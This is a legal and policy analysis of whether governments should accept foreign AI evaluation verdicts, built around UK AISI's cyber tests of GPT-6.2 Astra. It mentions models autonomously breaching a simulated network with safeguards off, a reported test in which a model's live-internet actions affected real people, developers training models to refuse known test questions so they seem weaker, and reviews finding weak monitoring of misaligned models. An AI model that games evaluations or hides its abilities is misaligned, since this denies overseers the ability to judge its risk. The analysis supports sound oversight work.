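On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, which had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as the institute's hardest hacking test. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), each model had to find its own way through a network with no planted weak route and a security design that experts had reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest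 cyber test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about its performance on this network. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its success rate there is at least 78%. The p in the decision rule, however, is the probability that releasing the model would do serious harm. To estimate p from the success rate, a regulator has to consider the conditions of the test.

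Several test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but less to search. Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failures do not show that it is incapable of the task.

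UK AISI gave no pass or fail, but it said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If another government's regulator adopted the "Critical" rating, it would be adopting a threshold that OpenAI set, along with UK AISI's judgement that the results supported placing the models at that level.

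The word "hardened" is also open to interpretation. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The tests were different, so both findings can be right. But someone has to decide how well defended a network must be before breaking into it counts as crossing the risk threshold, and more test runs would not settle that.

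The reply works quite well here, because an official in Brussels or Sacramento could accept the success counts, costs and test conditions without adopting anyone's view of tolerable risk. Testing with the safeguards off was also a choice, but a useful one, since it separated what the models can do from how well OpenAI restrains them. The available figures on how well it restrains them come from OpenAI itself, which reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the other 8.5% is tolerable depends on how many people would try, what they could do with the answers, and how much harm the public is willing to risk.

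The same report would then inform different decisions under the two legal systems. Applying California's definition would mean judging whether the models pose a material risk of a single incident that harms more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The test did not measure damage. The AI Office would have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards and extra vetting of users reduce the systemic risk to an acceptable level, and how much weight to give the loss to defenders if it restricted the model.

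A regulator would also have needed the results before the public report was published. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before the report came out. A regulator that waited for the report could not have made a decision until the model was already on sale.

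## The objection that nobody at home answers for a foreign verdict

Accepting a foreign verdict could weaken democratic control even if the verdict arrives before the model goes on sale and the testers applied exactly the threshold that the accepting regulator would have chosen. If Californians think their state is too lax about AI, they can vote out their legislators, and the legislators can question a state regulator, cut its budget or rewrite its powers. California's legislators have none of these powers over an institute in London, which answers to British ministers and, through them, to British voters.

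The lack of anyone at home to answer for a verdict would matter most after something went wrong. Suppose the British began to issue verdicts, California had to accept them, and a model the British had passed helped criminals shut down hospitals in Sacramento. The state regulator could say the law had left it no choice, and legislators could say they had trusted the experts. A legislative committee could invite the British testers to explain themselves, but the testers could decline.

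Critics have made this argument mostly about treaties, trade and federalism, not AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* comes closest in the AI literature. It holds that a safety standard is legitimate only if all the relevant countries endorse it, and links this to whether they are involved or represented. No court appears to have ruled on a law that recognises another government's AI tests, so lawyers have to infer the limits of such a law from other fields.

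The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the law requires the regulator to accept a foreign pass or only permits it to rely on one, in which case the regulator must still defend its own decision.

### Dorf on laws that change when another government's rules change

Legislatures often write laws that refer to another government's rules. A state tax code may adopt the federal definition of income, so when Congress changes the definition, the state's tax changes too, without a vote in the state. The law professor Michael Dorf calls this dynamic incorporation in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008). He grants that it can save work, produce better rules and help governments solve problems that none can solve alone. But it also delegates lawmaking power. The harder the arrangement is to revoke, in law or in practice, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty, which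 for a democracy means losing self-government.

Dorf's analysis still applies even though a test result is not a law, because a binding law that names a tester adopts whatever methods and standards that tester uses at any given time. If a state had decided in 2024 that a pass from the US AI Safety Institute was enough, its law would have read the same after the institute became CAISI the next year, but a body with different priorities would have been deciding what counted as a pass. OpenAI's 2025 request to Governor Newsom raised a similar problem, because compliance in California would have depended partly on a Code of Practice written for the EU.

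Dorf classifies incorporation by its direction. It is "upward" when a state adopts federal law, which Dorf (2008), in *A Blog Post Combining Two of My Esoteric Interests*, counts as foreign to the state. It is "horizontal" when one country adopts another's law, as newly independent countries sometimes do with the law of their former ruler. He found few true horizontal examples. California would incorporate upward if it accepted CAISI's verdicts, and the EU horizontally if it accepted UK AISI's.

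The objection is weaker when a state accepts federal tests. Californians elect 52 members of the House of Representatives and two senators, who can question CAISI and vote on its budget, whereas EU voters have no representatives in the British Parliament. Dorf argues that such representation reduces the democratic loss but can't fully offset it. A state that follows federal testers still gives up the chance to disagree with the national majority, which is a large part of the reason for having a state AI law.

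A legislature can avoid the problem by adopting another government's test as it stood on a particular date. That works well for rules that change slowly, but AI tests go out of date quickly, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Astra models on Zero Energy suggests. Regulators required by law to use the tests of 2025 would soon learn little from them about new models. Lawmakers therefore have a strong practical reason to choose the dynamic form, which adopts later changes to the test as well, even though it is harder to justify democratically.

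### Recognition as a transfer of authority

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes mutual recognition as a transfer of regulatory authority from the host country, where a company sells its product, to the home country, where the product comes from. The transfer is horizontal, between governments rather than up to a global body. People in the host country bear the consequences of the home country's decisions, which has made recognition unpopular even among close partners. When the European Commission proposed applying home-country rules to most services in the EU, politicians from left and right objected that this could threaten the host countries' social and economic order.

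British tests of American models don't fit this pattern. For an OpenAI model on sale in France, the host is the EU and the home country is the United States. If the EU recognised a British verdict on that model, it would transfer authority to a third country. A home regulator can usually discipline the company it inspects, but UK AISI cannot, so the EU would be handing a decision it can enforce to a body without that power.

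Nicolaidis and Shaffer's work also supports a reply. They stress that recognition is always conditional, that governments agree on the conditions in an often highly political process, and that each government chooses whether to take part. They add that countries routinely recognise each other's rules by default. When the United States imports computer chips from Korea, it accepts without a vote that Korean factories made them under Korean environmental law.

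With AI, too, a state that has no law of its own already lives with whatever developers and other governments decide about a model's release. If its legislature debated and passed a recognition law, voters would at least know whom to blame for the arrangement. Recognition reduces accountability only where a state would otherwise have made its own decision.

### What American agencies may hand to outsiders

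Some American critics reject any legal role for foreign governments. In *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2015), Larkin, a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to import plants or animals in violation of a foreign country's law. Larkin called it absurd to think that the United States would let a foreign government govern Americans. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012) reports that many commentators see transfers of power to international bodies as a threat to American democracy, because Americans have limited control over those bodies.

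The courts have not gone as far as Larkin. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for importing lobster in breach of Honduran rules, even though Honduran authorities decided after the trial that some of those rules were invalid. Congress can therefore attach American legal consequences to foreign law, but agencies have much less freedom to do so without clear permission from Congress.

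The leading case on agencies is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The legal question was whether competitors would be "impaired" without access. For some equipment, the FCC let state commissions answer that question market by market. It promised to step in if a state did nothing for nine months, but it did not promise to review what the states decided.

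The court struck this arrangement down. It held that an agency may generally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders, "private or sovereign", unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The court reasoned that an agency remains responsible for its subordinates' decisions, but when an outsider decides, voters may not know whom to hold accountable, and the outsider may pursue its own goals. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with putting in order an area of law that had seemed a "confusing mess" to him as a young clerk.

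The opinion also lists three ways an agency may use outsiders. The agency may have them gather facts, ask them for advice, or make its own approval depend on their decision if the two are reasonably connected. For the last, the court cited a federal seashore that issued vehicle permits only to drivers who already had a permit from the neighbouring town. But an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision and call it advice.

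An AI regulator could probably use a foreign test under any of these headings, as long as it made the final decision. The closest parallel is *Tabor*, an older case about actuaries that the D.C. Circuit discussed. A federal board let applicants pass either its own examination or one run by a recognised private society. This was lawful because the board supervised the process and had only created a short cut to meeting its own requirement. An American regulator could treat a British hacking test as a similar short cut, but would find it much harder to supervise because it has no authority over British testers.

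The FCC had argued that the states were only finding facts. The court disagreed, because the states also decided how to define a market and how to apply the standard to it. AI testers find facts when they count successes, but a court could say they go beyond fact-finding when they decide which dangers to look for and whether a result meets the standard for a "Critical" rating.

*US Telecom* limits federal agencies, so it doesn't bind a state agency, though a state court might find its reasoning persuasive. It also leaves the legislature free to authorise a delegation. A binding law would give the agency the permission that the FCC lacked, so opponents would have to argue that the legislature itself had gone too far.

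The D.C. Circuit came close to answering that question two years later but did not. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses they jointly accepted as critical. At a meeting in 2004, they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, including 7,659 tons of new production, and set conditions on the use of existing stocks. An environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for ignoring those conditions.

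In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Council because the decisions of the 2004 meeting were not "law" that American courts could enforce. If they were law, Congress might have given lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. To avoid those questions, the court read the treaty as creating a continuing political commitment. It compared the case to a hypothetical fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The court wrote that no one would say those members had made American law.

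Suppose the United States joined a treaty on AI testing whose members met every year to decide which test results were good enough. After this case, a court would probably treat those later decisions as diplomatic promises unless Congress had clearly made them binding. If Congress had, the court might have to face the constitutional question. The ruling does not prevent a regulator from giving weight to a foreign report.

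### State constitutions and future outside law

State courts have been stricter with their own legislatures. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), quoted in *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013), the California Supreme Court said that the state may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but that an attempt to adopt that jurisdiction's future rules is "generally held to be an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power". South Dakota's supreme court repeated the distinction in *State v. Johnson*, a case about a drug law that referred to a federal act "and all amendments".

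A federal court voided part of a Utah statute in 1983 because the legislature could not delegate to the federal government its duty to make state law. Since 1996, Utah agencies that incorporate outside material into a regulation have had to give its date, issue or version, according to *More on Incorporation by Reference*, a page from the state's rules office. A Utah regulator that adopted a British testing protocol would therefore have to name the version, and would presumably have to amend its regulation to use the next one.

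A binding AI law is open to challenge under this doctrine if the testing government can change what counts as a pass. But in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation in a proposed ordinance that would have tied firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to the average paid by the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra's voters would have made the basic policy choice themselves, and Alhambra was protected because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay its firefighters.

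A government whose own public will use a model has a reason to test it carefully, and other governments can benefit from that care. They are less protected when the tester has another aim, such as CAISI's mandate to resist foreign regulation.

Rossi (2016), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law*, argues that courts should drop the blanket ban on states adopting future federal law. He recommends putting an accountable body, such as a state agency, between the federal rule and its effect in the state, and letting courts review the result. SB 53 follows this pattern for incident reports, since California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If the office chose badly, Californians would know which state body had made the choice.

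### State dealings with foreign governments

A US state that wants to use British tests faces further limits, because the Constitution gives foreign relations mainly to the federal government. It forbids states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power.

The Supreme Court has read the second rule narrowly. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a joint tax commission that a group of states had set up without the consent of Congress. The Court reasoned that the states had not delegated sovereign power to the commission, each was free to reject its rules, and each could leave at any time. A permissive arrangement with the UK would have all three features, but a binding one might lack the first two.

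California has already tested these limits. It links its market in greenhouse gas permits with Quebec's, so a company in California can comply using permits that Quebec issued. The Trump administration sued, and in 2020 a federal district court upheld the arrangement against claims under both rules and a broader claim that California had interfered in foreign affairs. The case helps supporters of recognition because California was accepting a foreign government's permits as valid under its own law. But only one trial judge decided it, and carbon permits raise fewer security concerns than tests for cyberweapons.

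Even without an agreement, a state law can fail if it obstructs federal policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had since imposed its own sanctions and given the president discretion over them. The Court extended this principle to presidential agreements in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). It held that a California law requiring insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies conflicted with agreements the president had made with European governments.

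These cases could matter if a state required developers to obtain a British test. The Trump administration reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI, then withdrew the request. Had the request stood, a state law requiring developers to give UK AISI access would have directly opposed federal policy. But an informal request to companies is a weaker basis for overriding a state than the statute in *Crosby* or the international agreements in *Garamendi*.

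In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that Oregon's courts had intruded on foreign affairs by passing judgement on communist regimes. The courts had done so while applying a state law that let people abroad inherit property only if their own country met certain conditions. A state that published a list of governments it trusted to test AI honestly could invite a similar challenge, though states also examine foreign law in many routine matters, such as divorces. The safest course is probably to set technical criteria for a test and accept any that meets them, whoever ran it.

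### Delegation and the Meroni cases in the EU

EU law on delegation begins with *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two bodies under Belgian private law to run a scrap-metal scheme, and they charged steelmakers levies. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervises how the outside body uses them. It may not delegate wide discretion, because that would give real policy choices to people the treaties had not made responsible for them.

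The Court applied the principle less strictly in 2014. An EU regulation had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The UK argued that this broke the *Meroni* rule. The Court disagreed, because the regulation set detailed criteria for a ban and the EU's courts could review each ban.

Neither case involved a foreign government, so they apply to AI tests only by analogy. A binding law that let officials at a British institute decide how much danger was too much would give them wide discretion, and EU courts could not review how they used it. The law would be easier to defend if the institute applied detailed criteria that the EU had written. The EU already has agreements under which foreign bodies certify that some products meet the EU's own rules.

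A law that allows a regulator to rely on foreign tests, but doesn't require it to, raises few of these problems. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and the Commission decides what to do with their findings. It must give reasons for its decisions, and a British verdict alone would be a poor reason, especially if the developer has a right to see the evidence.

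### Schrems, Latombe and recognition in court

The EU's longest experience of judging another government's safeguards comes from data protection. Companies may freely send personal data from the EU to another country if the Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. Such a finding is a form of equivalence decision. The Commission has made three for the United States, and opponents have challenged all of them in court.

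| Arrangement | Judgment | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour (2000) | *Schrems I* (Court of Justice, 2015) | Struck down | The Commission had not established that US law gave essentially equivalent protection |
| Privacy Shield (2016) | *Schrems II* (Court of Justice, 2020) | Struck down | US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and Europeans had no effective remedy in court |
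| Data Privacy Framework (2023) | *Latombe* (General Court, 2025) | Upheld | A new US review court was independent enough |

Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, began the first case by complaining to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. The Court of Justice held that a national regulator must still examine such a complaint, even though only the Court can strike down the Commission's finding. It also told the Commission to check periodically that its finding was still justified.

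These judgments weaken the claim that nobody at home answers for recognition. A private citizen made the Commission answer for its trust in a foreign government, and he won twice. But Safe Harbour was in force for 15 years before the Court struck it down. The Commission also negotiated a replacement each time, partly because thousands of companies had come to depend on the arrangement, which is what Dorf means by a practical barrier to revocation.

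Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third finding. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed the following month. The court judged the finding by the facts and law of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it, and noted that the Commission has to monitor later changes. By the same reasoning, a 2024 finding that the US AI Safety Institute tested models adequately could have survived in court on the facts of that year, whatever happened to the institute afterwards, unless somebody reopened the question.

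The *Schrems* cases are only partly comparable to AI testing. They rested on rights to privacy, data protection and a fair hearing, and on a law that expressly required adequate protection abroad. The AI Act contains no procedure for accepting foreign tests of general-purpose models. If the EU created one, its courts would probably ask for evidence that the foreign testing was as good as the law required. If the AI Office merely used a foreign report as evidence, the courts would have less to review and would judge the AI Office's own decision.

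### The reply that the legislature chose recognition

Supporters of recognition can answer that a legislature keeps its authority when it adopts an arrangement it can revoke. Voters who dislike the arrangement can elect people who will end it. This answer is almost completely convincing when the law is permissive, because such a law lets the regulator use foreign test results as evidence but also lets it ignore them at any time without new legislation.

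Under a binding law, the reply works for the choice of tester but not for each verdict. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the British test, too soon for any legislature to act. An ordinary California bill takes effect the following January, and taking effect at once requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. The EU is slower. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and a repeal would need a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states. Revocation could protect the public from later mistakes, but not from a bad verdict on a model about to go on sale. Lawmakers could instead let the regulator set aside a single verdict, which would make the law much more like a permissive one. They could also require regular renewal votes.

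Revocation also depends on having a replacement for the foreign tests. A state that has relied on CAISI for five years may have no testers of its own. Its legislature could end the arrangement quickly, but its regulator would then know less about new models than before. A lack of testers threatens a permissive law too, because if nobody on the regulator's staff can disagree with the foreign testers, its decisions may become the rubber stamp that the *US Telecom* court warned about.

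### The reply that domestic testers are unelected too

The objection exaggerates how far elections control any technical test. Voters in Brussels and Sacramento don't elect the people who write test prompts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes AI safety institutes in general as "technocratic" bodies, and a voter in Lyon has about as much influence over an engineer at the AI Office as over one in London.

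But domestic experts work for officials whom voters or their representatives can remove. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, and can question the commissioner responsible for the AI Office long before it takes that step. It has neither power over a British minister. State legislators have a similar problem with federal testers, since federal agencies can usually stop their employees from testifying under a state subpoena.

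The reply largely succeeds under a permissive law, because the unelected experts at home who review the work of unelected experts abroad still answer to an elected government. Under a binding law, the reply shows only that domestic accountability is imperfect, which is a poor reason to give it up. In the Sacramento example, a permissive law would have let the committee summon the state official who accepted the British result and ask what she had read before signing.

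## The objection that test methods stay hidden from domestic oversight

A testing government can share a result but withhold its prompts, the number of attempts and the model's answers. If London sent the official in Sacramento only a two-page summary, she could tell the committee what the British had concluded but not whether they had tested the model well. A law that leaves a regulator free to disagree with the result doesn't solve this problem, because the regulator still needs to know how the testers got it.

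Parts of this objection have already come up in the debate about AI. An opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments, but it doesn't name any government that has complained. The United States has run a classified testing process since June 2026. The legal side of the objection comes mostly from competition, product safety and environmental law.

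### Why testers keep their methods secret

Publishing a test's questions may ruin the test. New models are trained on text from the web, which may include the questions and their answers. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public set, and several models did markedly worse on the new problems.

When a test measures dangerous abilities, the worry is that a developer will make its model look weaker than it is. Suppose one has 200 questions about nerve agents. A developer that had the list could train its model to refuse those questions, and the model would score zero even if it still answered reworded versions. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its queries, and the European Commission can require developers to switch off logging during its own evaluations.

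Some test material is also dangerous in itself, such as the marking key for a question about growing a pathogen, which contains correct instructions. The institute says that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about possible attackers. A published test could therefore show an adversary what intelligence agencies know.

Trade secrets are another reason for secrecy. Testers may handle an unreleased model, a version of it without safeguards, and the developer's own test results. UK AISI gives each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name, and divides its staff into groups that see only the information they need.

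These reasons apply mostly to the questions, the answers and the model. They are much weaker for the number of attempts, the money spent and the tools the model had, which are the details a foreign regulator most needs to judge elicitation. A terrorist gains little from learning that testers tried each task 20 times.

### What each overseer loses

Without those details, a regulator can't tell a weak model from a weak test. Suppose testers report that a model failed to carry out an attack, but not how often they tried. Before the test, the regulator thought it equally likely that the model had no ability at the task or that it would succeed on one attempt in ten. A capable model would fail a single attempt 90% of the time, so after one failure the probability that the model is capable is

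0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%.

If attempts are independent, a capable model would fail 20 in a row only 12% of the time, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. After 20 failures the probability is therefore

0.12 / (0.12 + 1) = 11%.

A summary that says only "the model failed" could mean either.

Legislators can ask an official whether the testers gave the model internet access or let it retry tasks, but she can't answer if nobody told her. Oversight is even harder when the results are classified, because few state legislators have a security clearance, and those who attend a secret briefing can't tell voters what they heard.

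Courts find it hard to review a decision when they can't see the tests behind it. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent pollution limits for cement plants back to the Environmental Protection Agency, partly because the agency had not disclosed its test results and procedures in time for manufacturers to comment on them. The case concerned a federal rule, so it would not bind a state agency that restricted a model. But a developer challenging such a restriction could make the same complaint, and the state agency could not answer it if the test details were held in London.

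If test methods stay hidden, outside scientists can't repeat the test and find mistakes in it. UK AISI often uses another language model to grade answers against an expert's marking scheme, and it accepts that such a grader may be biased. Nobody outside can check the grading without the scheme. If ten regulators rely on the same test, an undetected error affects ten decisions. Disclosure by the testers can help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that UK AISI itself published a report on hacking tests with live internet access, in which a model's actions affected real people and organisations, and that the institute has since changed its practice of testing with live access.

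### A fine based on a confidential British test

Suppose UK AISI tells the Commission in confidence that a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. It sends a summary, an annex on methods, and the prompts with the model's answers. The Commission suspects the developer has breached its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks and wants to fine it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

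Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer can ask to see the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. Under Article 8, the developer itself receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The complete file normally goes to a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has hired and named in advance. They may not share its contents with the developer, and the Commission can require them to read documents at its own premises.

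| Document | What the developer's staff see | What its outside lawyers and experts see |
|---|---|---|
| British summary, cited in the findings | A redacted copy | Normally the full text |
| Methods annex, not cited | Nothing, unless the outside group persuades the Commission to release a redacted copy | Normally the full text |
| Prompts and answers, not cited | Probably nothing | The full text, a redacted copy or nothing, depending on the harm from disclosure |
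| The Commission's internal notes on the test | Nothing | Nothing |

So the developer's experts could probably check how the British had scored the 30 failures. But they might not have time to repeat the test, because the Commission can set a deadline as short as 21 days for a written reply, and UK AISI's most demanding tests can take several weeks.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside group, but only if it finds that the likely harm to whoever submitted the document outweighs the document's importance to the developer's defence. This wording suits a company with trade secrets better than a government with weapons research. If a pathogen recipe leaked, most of the harm would fall on the public rather than UK AISI, though the Commission could argue that harm to the British public counts as harm to the British government.

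Another provision might let the Commission withhold the whole test. The right of access does not cover confidential information or internal documents of the Commission, national authorities or "other competent authorities", a term the regulation does not define. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so it would be an odd fit, but the Commission could argue that it qualifies. Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission could still disclose whatever it needed to prove the infringement.

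Article 9 generally protects confidential information, but the supplier cannot veto disclosure. The Commission can ask for a redacted version with a short description of each deletion, and if the supplier doesn't provide one, the Commission can treat the document as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest requires disclosure. The supplier then has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission can set a release date at least a week after notifying it of the decision. Anyone who volunteers a document, as the British would here, is taken to agree that the developer may get access under Article 8. The article refers to "natural or legal persons", so it may not cover a foreign government's institute.

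British officials would probably hesitate to send their test on these terms. If the material were classified, a 2020 agreement between the EU and the UK would forbid the Commission from passing it on without the UK's written consent. They would most likely send only the summary, or negotiate conditions first.

A fine that rested on the summary alone would be vulnerable in court. The Court of Justice considered secret evidence in *Kadi II* (2013), a case about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. It held that judges may examine evidence that the accused has not seen, but must consider how far the secrecy weakens it as proof. If the authority won't show the evidence to the judges either, they must decide without it. The Commission would do better to treat the British result as a tip and run its own evaluation, using the access to models that the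 same regulation sets out.

The access rules also protect developers much better than they protect the public, because they apply only once the Commission has accused somebody. If the British had wrongly reported that the safeguards held, the Commission would open no case, the developer would have no reason to complain, and no outside expert would ever read the methods annex. A false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, yet it might escape the close scrutiny that a false alarm would receive.

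### Public.Resource.Org and access to standards

People outside a case have to rely on the EU's general law on access to documents. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know used it to ask the Commission for four harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Three covered toy safety, and the fourth described how laboratories should simulate wear on coated metal to test whether it releases nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell these documents.

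In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* that the public interest in disclosing harmonised standards prevailed. It held that these standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* connects the ruling to the standards' legal effect, since authorities presume that a product made to such a standard meets the corresponding legal requirements.

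The ruling can clearly cover test methods, since one of the four standards was a laboratory method. Whether it covers a particular method depends on that method's legal effect. If the EU presumed that any model that passed a named British protocol complied with the AI Act, the protocol would serve the same function as a harmonised standard, and there would be a strong case for publishing it. If the AI Office merely used a British report as evidence, the protocol would have no such effect, and the ruling would do little to help anyone who wanted to read the protocol.

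The ruling would not give access to the most sensitive material. It concerned the exception for commercial interests, which a public interest in disclosure can override. The same law has a separate exception for public security and international relations, with no such override, and test questions about weapons would almost certainly fall under it. The law also applies only to documents that EU institutions hold, so it does not cover a protocol held only in London. A scientist in Lyon could request the protocol under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which is open to people of any nationality, but that act also has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

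The ruling therefore supports, at most, publishing what a test measures and what counts as a pass. The questions could stay secret, just as a school can publish a syllabus without releasing the exam questions in advance.

### What Anthropic's public reports left out

The best evidence that a public version can mislead comes from a company's report rather than a government's. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with parts removed, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think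 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples did not change METR's conclusion about the overall risk, since METR thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities. They would matter more for a stronger model, whose developer would have to depend more on monitoring. The review was also fairly lightweight, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

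The August report also left out some of Anthropic's doubts about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence may well have been true, but a regulator with a threshold of 2 would have wanted to know how close the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

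Redactions do not always hide something important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its redaction statement, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But an outsider cannot tell by looking at a redaction whether it is harmless or misleading.

A government institute has less reason than a company to make the company's safeguards look good. But it may have other reasons to leave things out, such as protecting its access to models or, in CAISI's case, resisting foreign regulation. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison between the public and private versions of a government's AI test, so how often government summaries mislead is unknown.

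### Open tools and published protocols

UK AISI has already made part of its method public. It writes its tests with Inspect, its own open-source software. Inspect handles the prompts, gives a model tools, runs conversations with it and grades the answers. The CEPA piece praises the institute for publishing its methods and findings on Inspect instead of keeping them proprietary.

That praise goes too far. Anyone can read the software and run public tests with it, which makes its faults easier to find, but the software does not show which secret questions UK AISI asked or how hard it tested a particular model. Sharing the logs that Inspect keeps of each run would be more useful, because they record what the model did and how many attempts it had. Logs of a weapons test would contain dangerous answers, so testers would have to remove those first.

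Testers could also publish the protocol and keep the questions secret. Before it gets access to a model, UK AISI already writes a plan that covers the tasks, the comparison with humans or other models, the scoring and the guidelines for elicitation. If it published the plan, a foreign regulator could see whether the testers planned to try each task once or 20 times. Testers could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. In a later dispute, a judge allowed to see the questions could confirm that nobody had swapped them.

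A published plan would still leave out much of the elicitation. UK AISI's plans do not include the final prompts and tool settings, because testers work those out only once they have the model. A regulator could learn from the plan that the testers had set aside a week for writing prompts, but could not tell whether the prompts were good.

### Reviewers with confidential access

Someone both governments trust could read the full test and report on it. METR's work shows that this can produce real criticism. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks from automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

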